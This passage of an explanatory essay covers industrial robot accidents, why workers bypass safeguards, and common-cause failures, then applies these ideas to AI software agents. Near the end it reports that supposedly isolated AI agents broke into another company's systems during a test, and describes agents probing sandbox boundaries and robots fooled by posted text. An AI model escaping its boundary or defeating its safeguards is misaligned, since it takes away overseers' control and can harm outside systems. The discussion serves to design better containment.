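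The cells where these workers died may not all have had proper fences. The law does not require employers to have an outside specialist check that a cell complies. Lim Sung-soo, a professor of mechanical engineering at Kyung Hee University, told the newspaper that missing or malfunctioning safeguards cause about 60% of robot accidents. The other percentages in the article don't all refer to the same group of accidents.

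| Share | What happened | Accidents it refers to |
|---|---|---|
| About 90% | The person got caught, most often between the arm and a nearby structure | Fatal accidents |
| About 60% | A safeguard was missing or malfunctioned | All robot accidents |
| About 60% | The person was doing non-routine work, such as repair, inspection or preparation | "Accidents", with no statement of whether these were fatal |
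| About 83% of the non-routine cases | Nobody had stopped the robot | The same "accidents" |

If the last two figures cover all accidents, they mainly describe people who survived, because few of the accidents are fatal. Asia Business Daily's *Robot Mistakes Person for Box... 40s Worker Dies in Crushing Accident* reports 355 casualties from industrial robots in 2011–2020, of whom 29 (about 8%) died.

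In either case, about half of the accidents happened during non-routine work on a robot that nobody had stopped (the product of the last two figures). The two 60% figures can't be added together. If both refer to all accidents, at least a fifth must have involved both non-routine work and a faulty or missing safeguard.

Accidents with other machines follow a similar pattern. Korean researchers studied 272 reports of manufacturing workers who died after getting caught in machinery of any kind, and found that about 54% of the accidents happened during non-routine tasks (Asia Business Daily's *Half of 'Kkiim' Accidents Occur During Repair and Maintenance... Inadequate Protective Measures*).

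The high share of people who were caught rather than struck may partly reflect how officials classify accidents. An accident in which a robot hits someone and pushes them against a machine could count as either. In the United States, 78% of the 41 deaths that Layne counted involved a robot striking a worker, according to Safety+Health's *Study of robot-related worker deaths highlights safety challenges*.

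Segye Ilbo also cites a comparison by the Korea Occupational Safety and Health Agency, in which Korea has about 0.006 robot deaths a year per 1,000 robots, against 0.004 in the United States, 0.003 in Japan and Britain, and 0.002 in Germany. Because these rates are per robot, they already account for Korea's high robot density, which was 1,012 robots per 10,000 manufacturing workers in 2022, 6.7 times the international average.

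Korea's record looks worse than Germany's, but the size of the difference is uncertain. With rounding alone, the Korean rate could be anywhere from about two to four times the German one. At Britain's rate, a country with 30,000 robots would average one death about every 11 years, so a single accident could change its rate considerably. The comparison also leaves out how often people go near the robots.

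Most robot accidents happen during non-routine work, such as repairs. Jang Young-jae, a professor at the Korean university KAIST, believes people should not work alongside robots at all and should manage unmanned factories from outside. This would protect people during normal production, but somebody would still have to go in when a robot broke down.

### A gap beside the gate

A Michigan operator died in July 1984 in a die-casting cell much like the one described earlier. A robot took each casting from a machine, dipped it in a tank and put it in a press, in a cycle of about a minute. A safety rail with an interlocked gate ran along two sides.

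NIOSH's *Fatal Accident Summary Report* describes two gaps in this barrier, one 32 inches (81 cm) wide between the gate and the die-casting machine and the other 19 inches (48 cm) wide at the far end of the rail. The 34-year-old operator either walked through a gap or climbed past the rail while the robot was running. Nobody knows why he went in. He had an air gun, so he may have been cleaning up scrap metal, but another employee usually did that job with the robot on hold, according to CDC's *Occupational Fatality Associated with a Robot*.

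The back of the robot pinned the operator against a steel pole. The robot stalled but kept pressing on his chest. A colleague at the next machine could not see into the cell, and went to look only after hearing air hiss for 10 to 15 minutes. The first hand-held controller workers tried did not free the operator, so they fetched one from another robot. He died five days later.

NIOSH concluded that the worker's behavior may have been the main factor. He had finished a week of robot training three weeks earlier, and colleagues had seen him inside the running cell before and warned him about it. But this conclusion does little to help prevent similar accidents, because the training and warnings had already failed. The cell's layout relied on people entering through the gate, but walking through an 81 cm gap was at least as easy and did not stop the robot.

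The employer later replaced the rail with a chain-link fence that covered the gaps. NIOSH's investigation report says this made unauthorized entry impossible. Three of the agency's researchers, Sanderson, Collins and McGlothlin, wrote only that it made such entry more difficult (*Robot-related fatality involving a U.S. manufacturing plant employee*, 1986). Their wording is better because, as they point out, people can climb a fence.

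The steel pole was a safety measure meant to stop the arm if the robot went out of control, but it also created the place where the robot could crush someone. Neither the operator nor the managers had recognized this danger, perhaps because people watch a robot's arm and pay less attention to its back end.

Sanderson and colleagues advise against using such poles. *Preventing the Injury of Workers by Robots* (1984), an alert that NIOSH issued after the death, recommends barriers to keep people out of the space between a pole and the robot. Removing the pole is simpler if something else, such as mechanical stops inside the robot, can limit the arm's movement.

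### Going in to make a repair

A complete fence would have made the Michigan accident much less likely, but a fence does little to protect people who work inside it. CDC cites two early surveys of non-fatal robot injuries, one from Japan and one from Sweden. Unauthorized entry accounted for 11.2% of the injuries in Japan and 5.1% in Sweden. In both countries, the largest share happened while someone was programming or repairing the robot. In *Proposal of Revision of Regulations Based on Labour Accident Analysis*, Hoshi, Ikeda and colleagues (2012) still found that robot accidents in Japan most commonly happened when people entered the robot's working area for maintenance and inspection.

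In July 1981, a robot killed Kenji Urada, a 37-year-old maintenance worker, at a Kawasaki Heavy Industries plant in Akashi, Japan. Accounts agree that he was dealing with a fault at the time, but differ on how he came to be in the robot's path and whether it crushed him or stabbed him in the back.

*産業用ロボットの特別規制について* ("On the special regulation of industrial robots"), a report by Fujimori for Japan's labor ministry, gives the account closest to an official record. Fujimori writes that Urada was inspecting and servicing equipment around the robot when its arm pressed against his back and ruptured his internal organs. Fujimori treats the death as an example of a robot suddenly resuming normal operation during an emergency repair, and does not mention anyone climbing a fence.

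Sanderson and colleagues describe a Japanese repairman, probably Urada, who climbed over a safety fence while the robot was running and died when it pushed him into a grinding machine. According to press reports from 1981, opening the barrier would have cut the power, but he jumped over it and then seems to have started the robot by accident. The International Labour Organization used the case as a warning and blamed most robot accidents on human error (Los Angeles Times' *Robots May Imperil Safety, Group Warns*).

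A different assumption failed in each version. In Fujimori's, the mistake was to assume that a stopped robot would stay stopped. If Urada climbed the barrier, the designers had wrongly assumed that people would use the gate. If he also started the robot himself, they had also wrongly assumed that nobody inside could start it. Lockout would have protected him in every version. A higher fence might have kept him out, but it would not have protected a repairer who had to be inside.

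Japan added rules for industrial robots to its safety regulations in 1983. Employers must fence a robot or take other measures to prevent dangerous contact, and must stop it for inspection, repair and cleaning unless the work requires it to be running. They must also give special training to people who program or inspect robots.

Official guidance accepts a rope or chain with a no-entry sign as one of several alternatives to a fence, provided the employer makes sure workers know the rule. Sanderson and colleagues rightly count ropes and chains as warnings that don't prevent entry. A rope would hardly have stopped someone willing to climb over a barrier.

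Robots still moved unexpectedly after the rules came in. In 1987 a Japanese official told the Associated Press that robots had killed ten people in nine years, six of them by moving unexpectedly (Los Angeles Times' *Japan Workers Killed by Industrial Robots*). A robot can do this without malfunctioning. While waiting for a signal from another machine, it may look switched off, then carry out the next step of its program when the signal arrives.

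In March 2018, a 63-year-old American worker died after a seemingly successful repair. According to OSHA's summary in The Machine Record's *Employee Is Killed When Struck By A Robotic Arm*, the worker entered a robot cell, adjusted a sensor, and then asked the operator to restart the equipment so the worker could watch the robots and check that the problem was fixed.

Three robots completed two cycles without incident. During the third, the worker stepped into one robot's area. The robot came down on the worker's head and pushed it onto a jig, a device that holds parts in place. A probe on the jig pierced the worker's skull.

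The failed assumption here was that someone could watch a running robot from inside the cell and stay clear of it. Two uneventful cycles may have made this seem safer than it was. The summary does not include the robots' speed, their operating mode, or how they could run with a person inside. However, the operator restarted them, whereas in manual mode the worker inside would have controlled them.

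NIOSH's 1984 alert had already recommended diagnostic instruments that let workers find most faults from outside the robot's range. A camera or a window might have been enough for this check. For work within the robot's reach, the agency wanted at least a second person ready to switch it off. A second person can help if someone gets pinned, as in Michigan, but is much less useful against a sudden blow to the head, because there may be no time to react.

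These mistakes are still common enough to concern regulators. In May 2026 the Korean labor ministry began inspections after a rise in crush accidents in manufacturing, and told employers to cut the power during maintenance and repair (Kim, 2026, *While total workplace deaths hit record low, manufacturing sector fatalities soar 79%*).

### A person behind the closed gate

Most interlocks let the robot run when the gate is closed, which is safe only if everyone is outside. In February 2019, an American worker looking for a fault in a laser entered a machine and closed its interlocked door. A robot arm then struck the worker and ruptured their intestines, according to the OSHA summary in The Machine Record's *Employee Ruptures Intestines When Struck By Robotic Arm*.

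The summary leaves out why the worker closed the door and what started the arm. The worker may have had to close the door to see the fault, because the laser would not run with it open. If so, the interlock worked as designed but made it impossible to do the job safely. Or the worker may have closed the door out of habit. In either case, the machine could move with someone inside because the door switch detected only the door's position.

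A worker can also be hurt when someone else starts the robot. In one of the Japanese deaths that Sanderson and colleagues describe, a worker started a welding robot while a colleague was still within its reach. The robot pushed the colleague into the equipment that held the parts.

A better fence would not have prevented either accident, and a solid fence might have made it harder to see the person inside. The simplest remedy is lockout, with a personal lock for everyone who enters, but each person has to remember to use their lock.

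Sensors can provide a backup. NIOSH's alert recommends motion sensors, light curtains or floor sensors that stop the robot when a worker crosses the barrier. But they need to cover the whole floor, because a light curtain across the gateway can't detect someone who has already walked through it.

### Why people bypass safeguards

Accident records rarely show how often people defeat safeguards without getting hurt, so Germany's accident insurers surveyed about 1,000 safety experts in a study that ran from September 2003 to December 2005. The experts estimated that people had permanently or temporarily tampered with safeguards on at least 37% of stationary industrial machines, according to DGUV.

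The figure covers machines in general, so it does not measure how often people bypass robot fences. It is also an estimate by experts, who may remember the worst workplaces most clearly. KAN's *Machine safety* (2012), from a German commission that represents workplace safety interests in standards work, instead applies the 37% to protective devices, which is a different claim because one machine can have several devices. DGUV's version is preferable because it comes from the insurers who commissioned the research.

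The researchers also recorded more than 200 cases of tampering in detail. Most involved recent machines with the CE mark, the manufacturer's declaration that a product meets EU requirements. In some cases, the machine's supplier had explained how to defeat the safeguard and provided the tools.

A second German survey, from late 2019 to summer 2022, questioned 840 workplace safety specialists. They estimated that more than a quarter of machines had been tampered with, and linked tampering to about 10,000 injuries a year, some fatal. EUROGIP's *GERMANY* (2022), a summary from a French organization that follows workplace risks in Europe, adds that company managers mostly tolerated the tampering.

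Tampering still appears to be widespread. It may have become less common, but both surveys relied on people's estimates, so the lower figure could also be the result of surveying a different group.

One reason people defeat a safeguard is that some jobs are difficult or impossible while it is working. British researchers studied people who defeated interlocks on CNC machines, which cut metal or other materials under computer control. According to HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, these people commonly did so when setting up the machine, trying out a program, clearing away metal shavings or removing rough edges. Both managers and operators saw this as normal. The sample was small, so it may not represent the whole industry.

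In the same research, poor machine design was a major influence, and operators often considered the guards impractical (*Report why CNC machine operatives defeat guard interlocks*). If a guard prevents someone from seeing whether the tool is cutting properly, they have to choose between obeying the rule and doing the job. A supervisor who expects the usual output is in effect requiring them to defeat the guard.

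Operators also bypass safety devices to save time. Suppose the casting arm jams ten times a shift, and the proper stop and restart takes three minutes longer than reaching in with the gate switch taped. Taping the switch saves the operator half an hour a shift. A factory owner in Changwon told Segye Ilbo that accidents happen when workers alter safety devices to keep production going. He called this carelessness, but an operator who saves the company time this way is also responding to an incentive.

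Experience can make the risk seem smaller than it is. If each entry past the taped switch has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing an injury, an operator who goes in ten times a day for 220 days a year has about an 80% chance of getting through ten years unhurt. Most operators would therefore conclude that the practice is safe. But a company with 50 such operators would have about 11 injuries over those ten years.

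### Making the safe way easier

Making the switch harder to defeat blocks only one way of bypassing the safeguard. Someone who can no longer tape the switch may climb the fence, remove a panel or ask a colleague to hold the gate shut. KAN therefore recommends paying more attention to users' needs, so that they have less incentive to defeat the safeguard. It traces much of the tampering to machines that provide no safe way to do setup, adjustment or troubleshooting.

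The plant could make it easier to run the casting cell without a bypass, starting by finding out why castings jam. A guide rail that straightens them on the conveyor might prevent most of the jams and remove most of the reasons to go inside. A window or camera would let the operator check the gripper from outside. If somebody still has to watch the arm from close up, the cell needs a slow mode that works with the gate open.

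A faster restart would help too. If restarting production after a jam takes three minutes because the robot has to return to its starting position, letting it resume safely from where it stopped would save time without weakening the interlock.

Management has to support the safer method. In the later German survey, tolerance of frequent tampering had a statistically significant association with accidents. This doesn't prove that tolerance causes accidents, since badly designed machines could lead to both. But two-thirds of the specialists thought a clear commitment from management would be particularly effective. Management also helps decide whether to buy machines that give people little reason to tamper.

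Sanderson and colleagues report that some European countries moved towards less guarding in the 1980s, to avoid a false sense of security and teach workers self-discipline. People may take more care without a fence, but self-discipline is a poor replacement for a fence around a machine that can kill someone after one mistake. The Michigan operator had recent training, long experience and a reputation for skill, and he still went near the robot, which he had nicknamed "Robby", while it was running.

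### Fewer severe injuries, more strains

Robots can change the work outside their area even if nobody enters it. In many Amazon warehouses, robots bring shelves to workers, who pick out items at fixed stations. The workers no longer walk long distances among the shelves, but they may repeat the same movements much faster.

Gordon Burtch, Brad Greenwood and Kiron Ravindran compared injuries in Amazon's robotic and conventional fulfillment centers. Robotic centers had 40% fewer severe injuries and 77% more non-severe ones, according to George Mason University's *Warehouse automation hasn’t made workers safer* (2025). The researchers counted an injury as severe if it caused someone to miss work, such as a broken bone or an injury from a bad fall. Non-severe injuries included sprains, strains and repetitive-motion problems, which often led to lighter duties but not to time off.

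Whether total injuries rise depends on the original mix of severe and non-severe injuries. If a conventional center had 50 of each, the same percentages would give 30 severe and about 89 non-severe injuries, raising the total from 100 to 119. The total would fall only if more than about two-thirds of the original injuries were severe. A strained wrist and a broken hip also count equally in the total, so a company could reasonably prefer the robotic center even with more injuries overall. The worker with the strained wrist may disagree, especially if the strain becomes chronic.

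The increase in non-severe injuries was especially large at busy times, such as Amazon's Prime Day sale and the winter holidays. The researchers also analyzed thousands of online posts by warehouse workers. People at robotic centers said the work was less exhausting, but some said they had to pick items two to three times as fast as workers elsewhere, and some reported burnout or "zoning out". People who post online may not be typical, but their complaints fit the injury pattern. Pace is a more likely cause of strains than contact with a robot.

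Simpler comparisons of Amazon's sites contradict one another. The Strategic Organizing Center, a coalition of labor unions, calculated that robotic sites had 7.9 serious injuries per 100 workers in 2019, a rate over 54% higher than at other sites (OnLabor's *Amazon's Approach to Robotics Is Seriously Injuring Warehouse Workers*). Amazon says that in 2022 its robotic sites had 15% fewer recordable incidents and 18% fewer lost-time incidents per worker than its other sites.

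The two sides have opposite interests, and they used different years and measures. The union figure may also count some injuries that led to lighter duties as serious, while Burtch and colleagues would call them non-severe. That could explain why robots appear to increase serious injuries in one comparison and reduce severe ones in the other. Robotic sites may differ from conventional ones in other ways, such as size or the goods they handle, so a raw difference can't show what the robots caused.

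A broader Bank of Korea study linked greater use of robots to 8% fewer workplace injuries and 16.9% fewer cases of permanent disability, according to The Korea Times' *Robots can reduce workplace injuries by 8%* (2023). Fewer low-skilled workers reported health problems in areas with more robots. Kim Hye-jin, who wrote the study, explains that companies usually give robots dangerous jobs such as welding and heavy lifting.

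The Korean and Amazon results are consistent, because replacing a welder removes a person from a dangerous job, while an Amazon picker stays and works faster. Where workers stay, automation needs limits on the pace of work as well as a barrier around the robots. George Mason University's account recommends rotating workers between tasks and setting realistic performance goals. It also warns that companies that track only lost workdays can miss repetitive injuries, because workers with these injuries often stay on the job.

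## Whether the enclosure fails independently of the machine

If an operator tapes the gate switch, a floor scanner can still stop the robot arm when he walks in. But an operator rushed enough to tape the switch may also turn off the scanner. Both safeguards then fail for the same reason, and the plant has much less protection than two independent safeguards would provide.

An independent layer is a safety measure that guards against the failure of the machine or of another safeguard, such as the gate switch, and does not fail for the same reason. A fault in a robot arm's program may disable a speed limit written into that program, but it has no effect on a steel fence around the arm, so only the fence is an independent layer.

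### How much a shared cause matters

Two failures are mathematically independent if knowing that one has happened doesn't change the probability of the other. Rausand's lecture slides on risk assessment, *Common Cause Failures*, start from this definition. If the failures are independent, an engineer can multiply their probabilities to get the probability that both happen.

Suppose the gate interlock and the scanner each fail once in 100 demands. If their failures are independent, both fail on the same demand once in 10,000 demands (0.01 × 0.01).

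Now suppose that a tenth of each device's failures have a cause that disables both. These shared failures have a probability of 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001. Each device's other failures have a probability of 0.009, and they sometimes coincide by chance. The total is

0.001 + 0.009² = 0.001081

or about once in 925 demands. Nine-tenths of the failures still have separate causes, but the pair is almost 11 times worse than the simple multiplication implies. If the interlock has failed, the chance that the scanner has failed too is about 11%, not 1%.

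Engineers call this calculation the beta-factor model, where beta is the share of failures that have a common cause. They can also use it to judge which improvements are worth making.

| Change to the two safeguards | All fail together about once in |
|---|---|
| None | 925 demands |
| Add a third safeguard with the same shared cause | 1,000 demands |
| Make each safeguard twice as reliable, with a tenth of failures still shared | 1,900 demands |
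| Prevent nine in ten of the shared failures | 5,500 demands |

The third safeguard adds so little protection because the model assumes that a shared cause disables all the safeguards at once. Rausand lists this assumption as a limitation. A real shared cause might disable only two of the three, so a third safeguard can add more protection than the table suggests.

Rausand distinguishes the root cause, which explains why one item failed, from the coupling factor, which explains why the same cause affected several. If humidity damages all the gas detectors in a production room, the humidity is the root cause and their shared location is the coupling factor. The detectors may fail a long time apart, so frequent testing may reveal the first failure before the others follow.

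Looking for coupling factors mostly means looking for similarities, such as the same design, software, location, procedures or maintenance staff. Installing two identical scanners protects a plant against a random fault in one of them, but not against a technician who misreads the manual and sets both scanners' fields too small.

The share of failures with a common cause is hard to estimate. According to Rausand, a checklist of about 40 questions in IEC 61508, a standard for electronic safety systems, gives values between 1% and 10% for sensors and for the devices that carry out the safety action, such as valves. For the logic that connects them, the range is 0.5% to 5%.

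Experience in the oil and gas industry suggests that such estimates can be too low. In *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015) reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six installations and suggested shares of 11% to 20% for different kinds of equipment. An industry handbook had used 5% to 7%. At 15%, the two safeguards in the example would fail together about once in 640 demands.

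Those percentages don't apply directly to a robot cell. They varied greatly between installations, some of which had no shared failures for certain equipment. They also describe items of the same kind, such as a group of gas detectors, whereas a fence and a scanner have much less in common. But Norway's petroleum regulator requires "sufficient independence" between safety barriers, and engineers there still seem to have overestimated how independent theirs were. A plant that has never looked for shared causes of failure could easily overestimate this by more.

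### What four boundaries share with the machine

A useful test of a boundary is to look for one event that would make the machine dangerous and the boundary ineffective at the same time.

| Boundary | What it shares with the machine | An event that could defeat both |
|---|---|---|
| Steel fence | The plant's estimate of the machine's reach | Someone fits a longer gripper and leaves the fence where it is |
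| Scanner with a certified safety controller | The brakes and the maintenance staff | The brakes wear out |
| Software geofence | The position signal, and often the computer and map | The truck's position is wrong by 20 m |
| Learned person-detector | Possibly the cameras, the training data or the whole model | Someone crouches, and the training images showed only people standing |

The steel fence is the most independent of the machine. Its gate is less independent than its mesh because the interlock needs wiring and a working way to stop the arm.

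A component shared by the machine and its enclosure is only a problem if its failure is dangerous. For example, a robot arm and the enclosure's interlock may use the same power supply, but the arm's brakes clamp when the power goes off, so a power cut stops production but doesn't injure anyone.

The scanner's independence from the arm depends largely on how it stops the arm. If it signals a certified controller that cuts the power itself, the controller can do so whatever the arm's program is doing. If it only sends the program a request to stop, a frozen program may not respond. In both cases the arm still has to brake, so the scanner can never be completely independent of it.

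A geofence on a truck's own computer can fail together with the truck's navigation, because both use the same position estimate. If that estimate is 20 m west of the true position, the truck may drive out of its area without the geofence detecting it. A second receiver and a separate computer would help, though both receivers might lose accuracy beside the same pit wall. An earth bank at the edge of the area would stop some trucks even if their position estimates were wrong.

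A learned person-detector may be very accurate on average and still add little protection. Suppose one encounter in 100 involves someone crouching, and the robot's own vision recognizes everybody who is standing and nobody who is crouching. If the separate safety camera learned from similar images, it may miss crouching people too. Each system then fails once in 100 encounters, and because they fail in the same encounters, the pair fails just as often. Testing them separately would not reveal the overlap, because each would succeed 99% of the time.

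People can also exploit a weakness that a robot and its safety system share. In a post announcing their robot-safety laboratory, Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson describe trials in which text on posters and bags got past the safety mechanisms of real robots. If the safety camera relied on the same kind of model as the robot, one poster might mislead both. Text would not mislead a light curtain, which only detects whether something blocks its beams.

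This is a reason to combine different technologies, even if one of them is cruder. A camera with a learned model can distinguish a person from a casting, which a light curtain can't do, and may prevent many unnecessary stops. But if the camera can overrule the light curtain, the cell's safety depends on the camera alone whenever it does.

### Learned safety components in EU law

The European Union's new machinery law, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), requires stricter checks for a short list of products, including safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". An outside body must assess these components, according to the European Parliament's summary of the law, *Regulation on machinery products*. If a manufacturer builds such a safety system into a machine instead of selling it separately, the requirement covers only that system.

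Ordinary devices for detecting people are on a second list, which does not always require outside assessment. A laser scanner and a self-evolving camera could therefore guard the same gate and go through different checks. This is reasonable because one criterion for the stricter list is uncertainty about how to assess the risks of a new technology, and engineers understand how laser scanners fail much better than how self-evolving cameras do.

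The regulation is less clear about which learned components count. Intertek (2025), a company that tests and certifies products, points out that it doesn't define "self-evolving behaviour". The phrase might cover only systems that keep learning after installation, or it might also cover those that learned during development and then stopped. Intertek says the vast majority of deployed systems have stopped learning, so the strict rule could apply to most learned detectors or to very few, depending on which reading is correct.

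A model that has stopped learning is easier to certify, but it could have been failing to detect crouching people from the start. The reason for wanting an outside assessment therefore applies both to models that have stopped learning and to those that are still learning, even if the wording turns out not to cover both.

Under the regulation, the control system of a self-evolving machine must also not make it act "beyond its defined task and movement space". Changes to the settings that could be hazardous are prohibited, including those the machine makes while learning. A truck that learned to widen its own geofence to finish sooner would break this rule.

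The rule about movement space applies to the control system and doesn't by itself require a separate boundary, so a maker might try to satisfy it with a geofence that runs on the computer controlling the machine. But the regulation also requires that faults and logic errors in a control system don't lead to hazardous situations. That is hard to guarantee for a heavy machine unless something outside the computer can stop it.

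Records of safety-related decisions by software must remain available for a year, and national authorities can request them to check that the machine complies with the law. These records could also help establish whether a detector missed someone, but the provision doesn't give independent accident investigators a right to see them.

An EU amending law that came into force on 27 July 2026 also changed how the AI Act applies to machinery. Most of the act's requirements for high-risk AI will no longer apply to machines directly. Instead, the European Commission must write them into the machinery rules by 2 August 2028, as EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) explains. The unofficial guide *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* lists these requirements, which include the duty to report serious incidents.

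Social Europe's *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe's workers* calls the change concerning because AI increasingly does work once done by mechanical safeguards or human judgment. The European Union says the requirements address problems such as unpredictable behavior and poor robustness. A person-detector can have both problems.

The criticism is partly right. From January 2027 until the Commission acts, machinery law will require a safe detector without the AI Act's more detailed requirements. But the act's own rules for AI in products don't apply until 2 August 2028, so the change need not lengthen the wait if the Commission meets its deadline. EUROGIP notes that the general safety requirements apply in full in the meantime, and manufacturers may use standards written for the AI Act to help show that they comply.

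### A robot that falls when the power goes off

An interlocked gate cuts the machine's power when someone opens it, which protects that person only if the machine is safe without power. The casting arm roughly is. But a two-legged robot stays upright only by constantly correcting its balance, so if its power is cut, it may fall on the person who opened the gate.

If a 60 kg robot topples and its center of mass drops by 0.75 m, it releases about 440 joules. In the earlier force-limiting example, the 150 N limit allowed a collision energy of about 0.4 joules. Only part of the falling robot's energy would go into a person it hit, but even a small part would be far more than 0.4 joules.

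EU machinery law normally requires a machine to cut the energy to its moving parts once they have stopped. It also allows the power to stay on if the machine's operation requires it, provided something monitors and maintains the stop. A humanoid robot could therefore stand still and keep balancing, or sit down and then switch off.

Both methods depend on the software that controls the robot's balance. If that software crashes, the robot may move dangerously and be unable to stop safely. The gate switch can work perfectly and still not protect anyone, because the last step in the stop depends on the failed software. The fence's mesh doesn't depend on that software, so a fence is arguably more important for a humanoid than for a fixed arm.

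The fence has to allow for how the robot falls. If a robot 1.7 m tall falls without bending, its head lands about 1.7 m from its feet, and its hands may land further away. A mesh fence must either stand beyond the reach of the falling robot or be strong enough to hold it up. A light curtain can't hold the robot up, so it must be far enough away to allow for falling as well as walking.

For planned entry, a plant could use guard locking, where the gate unlocks only after the robot has moved to a stand that supports it and then been powered off. Operators have to wait, so those who go in often have a reason to bypass the lock. Guard locking also doesn't help an operator who is already beside the robot when something goes wrong. A tether from an overhead rail could catch the robot in that case, but it would limit where the robot can walk.

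A robot with hands, built to use human tools and doors, may be able to work a gate latch designed for people. Opening the gate would still trigger the interlock, but the robot might then fall in the gateway or come to rest outside the fence. It might also reach a reset button or remove a guard panel. Alt and colleagues warn that advanced robots with access to their own hardware could remove its safety mechanisms, though they give no case of this happening.

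A humanoid told to fetch more castings might open the gate because its task requires it, just as the tidying robot puts away a protective sheet. The plant can prevent much of this by designing the cell as if the robot were an untrained person shut inside it. The latch should need a key or badge that the robot doesn't have, and the reset button and panel bolts should be out of its reach. Whether these precautions work depends on what the robot can do, so the plant would have to review them after software updates as well as hardware changes.

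### The unfinished standard for balancing robots

No finished international standard covers these robots in factories. In its proposal for one, ISO explains that the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes them, while ISO 10218 covers industrial robots but not the risks of robots moving around. ISO 13482 excludes industrial settings. ISO adds in the proposal that companies are already using such machines.

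The new standard, ISO 25785-1, was a committee draft under consultation in June 2026. According to ISO's summary, it covers legged and wheeled robots that "could become unstable in the absence of power", in workplaces where the public has limited or no access. Work began in July 2025 and should take three years, according to *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* by Novanta, a supplier that takes part in the working group. That would mean publication around mid-2028. The German standards body DIN lists a project, begun in January 2026, to adopt it as a European standard.

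Even then, the standard will cover only the robot. ISO plans a separate Part 2 on building robots into working installations, and decisions about fences, gates and layout belong largely there. The draft also leaves out hazards from dangerous loads such as molten metal, so a foundry could not rely on it for a humanoid that carries a ladle.

For now, companies have to make their own arrangements. *International Robotic Safety Conference 2025*, a trade-press article, says users of two-legged robots bear the risk of injuries and damage from falls. It lists the lack of standards among the most frequently mentioned barriers to widespread use of humanoids.

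The usual safeguard is still to keep people away from the robot. Alt and colleagues say that most tasks that require a robot to make contact with things currently need safety fences or similar equipment. This is too strong for robots in general, because small force-limited arms already work beside people without a fence. It makes more sense for humanoids, because limiting an arm's force does not remove the danger from the weight of the robot behind it. There is no comparable public count of how many humanoids work behind fences, rely on sensors, or only have a person watching them.

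### Harms that cross the fence

A laboratory robot could make something poisonous without leaving its enclosure or touching anyone. Alt and colleagues describe an automated laboratory that produces and releases a hazardous compound by accident, by its own choice or on someone's orders. They also describe a robot that hands a knife to a toddler. They argue that existing safety standards cover only immediate harm on impact, and that researchers need new methods for tracing the later effects of a robot's actions.

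The gap is real but overstated. The EU regulation already requires that materials and products "used or created" during a machine's use don't endanger people. Its list of safety components includes extraction systems for emissions and filters for hazardous substances, neither of which relates to collisions.

These rules work best when the maker knows what the machine will produce. The maker of a plastics press can find out which fumes it gives off and fit a suitable extractor. A laboratory robot that chooses its own experiments might make thousands of substances, and its maker can't test for all of them beforehand. The general duty still applies but is much harder to turn into a list of checks.

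A better fence wouldn't prevent harm from hazardous products that leave the enclosure. Filtered ventilation, which is also an environmental control, can contain a gas, but it has no effect on a sealed bottle that a technician carries out of the room. Similarly, the mesh around the casting cell doesn't protect anyone from a badly cut casting that leaves on the conveyor. If that casting becomes part of a car's brakes, it may hurt someone hundreds of miles away.

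Such harms need controls on what goes in and what comes out. A laboratory can limit which chemicals the robot has access to, require a chemist to approve unfamiliar experiments, and test products before they leave. A foundry can measure each casting. A company with human chemists or machinists would do much of this anyway, but a robot may work faster than people can check, so the company has to limit the robot's output to what they can check.

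The check also has to be independent of the robot. If the same camera guides the cutter and inspects the casting, a calibration fault could both produce a bad part and cause the inspection to pass it. A mechanical gauge costs little and doesn't depend on the camera's calibration.

### Does any of this carry over to software agents?

A software agent is an AI program that carries out tasks on a computer, such as writing code or using websites. It has no body to fence in, but its developer can limit which systems it can reach. Some of these limits are more like a steel fence than others, in that they don't depend on the agent working correctly.

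The closest equivalent is to disconnect the computer physically, with no cable or radio link to any other network. The agent then has no connection to send a message over, whatever it tries to do and however capable it is. As with the casting cell, the openings need attention, because people have to bring data in and take results out. The developer also has to make sure that nobody plugs the cable back in for convenience.

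Most agents instead run inside a software boundary that is supposed to block whatever the developer hasn't allowed. The boundary may share a processor, an operating system and administrators with the agent, in which case a single flaw or wrong setting can open it, much as a position error can defeat a truck's geofence. In August 2026, METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, reported that supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had broken into another company's systems during a test in July.

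The failure rates that engineers use for a gate interlock are also of limited use for a software boundary, because they assume that demands arrive more or less at random. A robot arm with a faulty program doesn't search the mesh for a weak panel, but a software agent may test its boundary systematically. Suppose the boundary wrongly allows one kind of request in 10,000. An agent that makes ten ordinary requests a day may not come across the flaw for years, but one that tries every kind will find it.

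Independence is still a useful aim, even though the failure probabilities can't simply be multiplied. A developer can enforce the boundary on separate equipment that the agent has no permission to change, and put different staff in control of it. A second AI model that monitors the agent is less independent if the two have the same origin. Two copies of one model share a design and training, which are similarities that Rausand tells engineers to look for. A simple rule that blocks all outgoing connections doesn't share a model's blind spots, though it may miss subtle misbehavior that a model would catch.

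Alt and colleagues think that robots are harder than other AI systems to confine, shut down or return to an earlier version. A company might have to send people to many warehouses, hospitals and homes to deal with a faulty fleet. Keeping every robot permanently online would make this easier but create security and privacy risks. Their argument is convincing for robots that move around, but a few panels of mesh confine a fixed arm more reliably than most software can confine an agent.

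The main drawback of disconnecting an agent, as with fencing in a care robot, is that it prevents much of the useful work. An agent that books travel or repairs a live website needs a connection. A disconnected agent can still write faulty code that somebody copies to a working system, so its output needs checking for the same reason as the castings on the conveyor.
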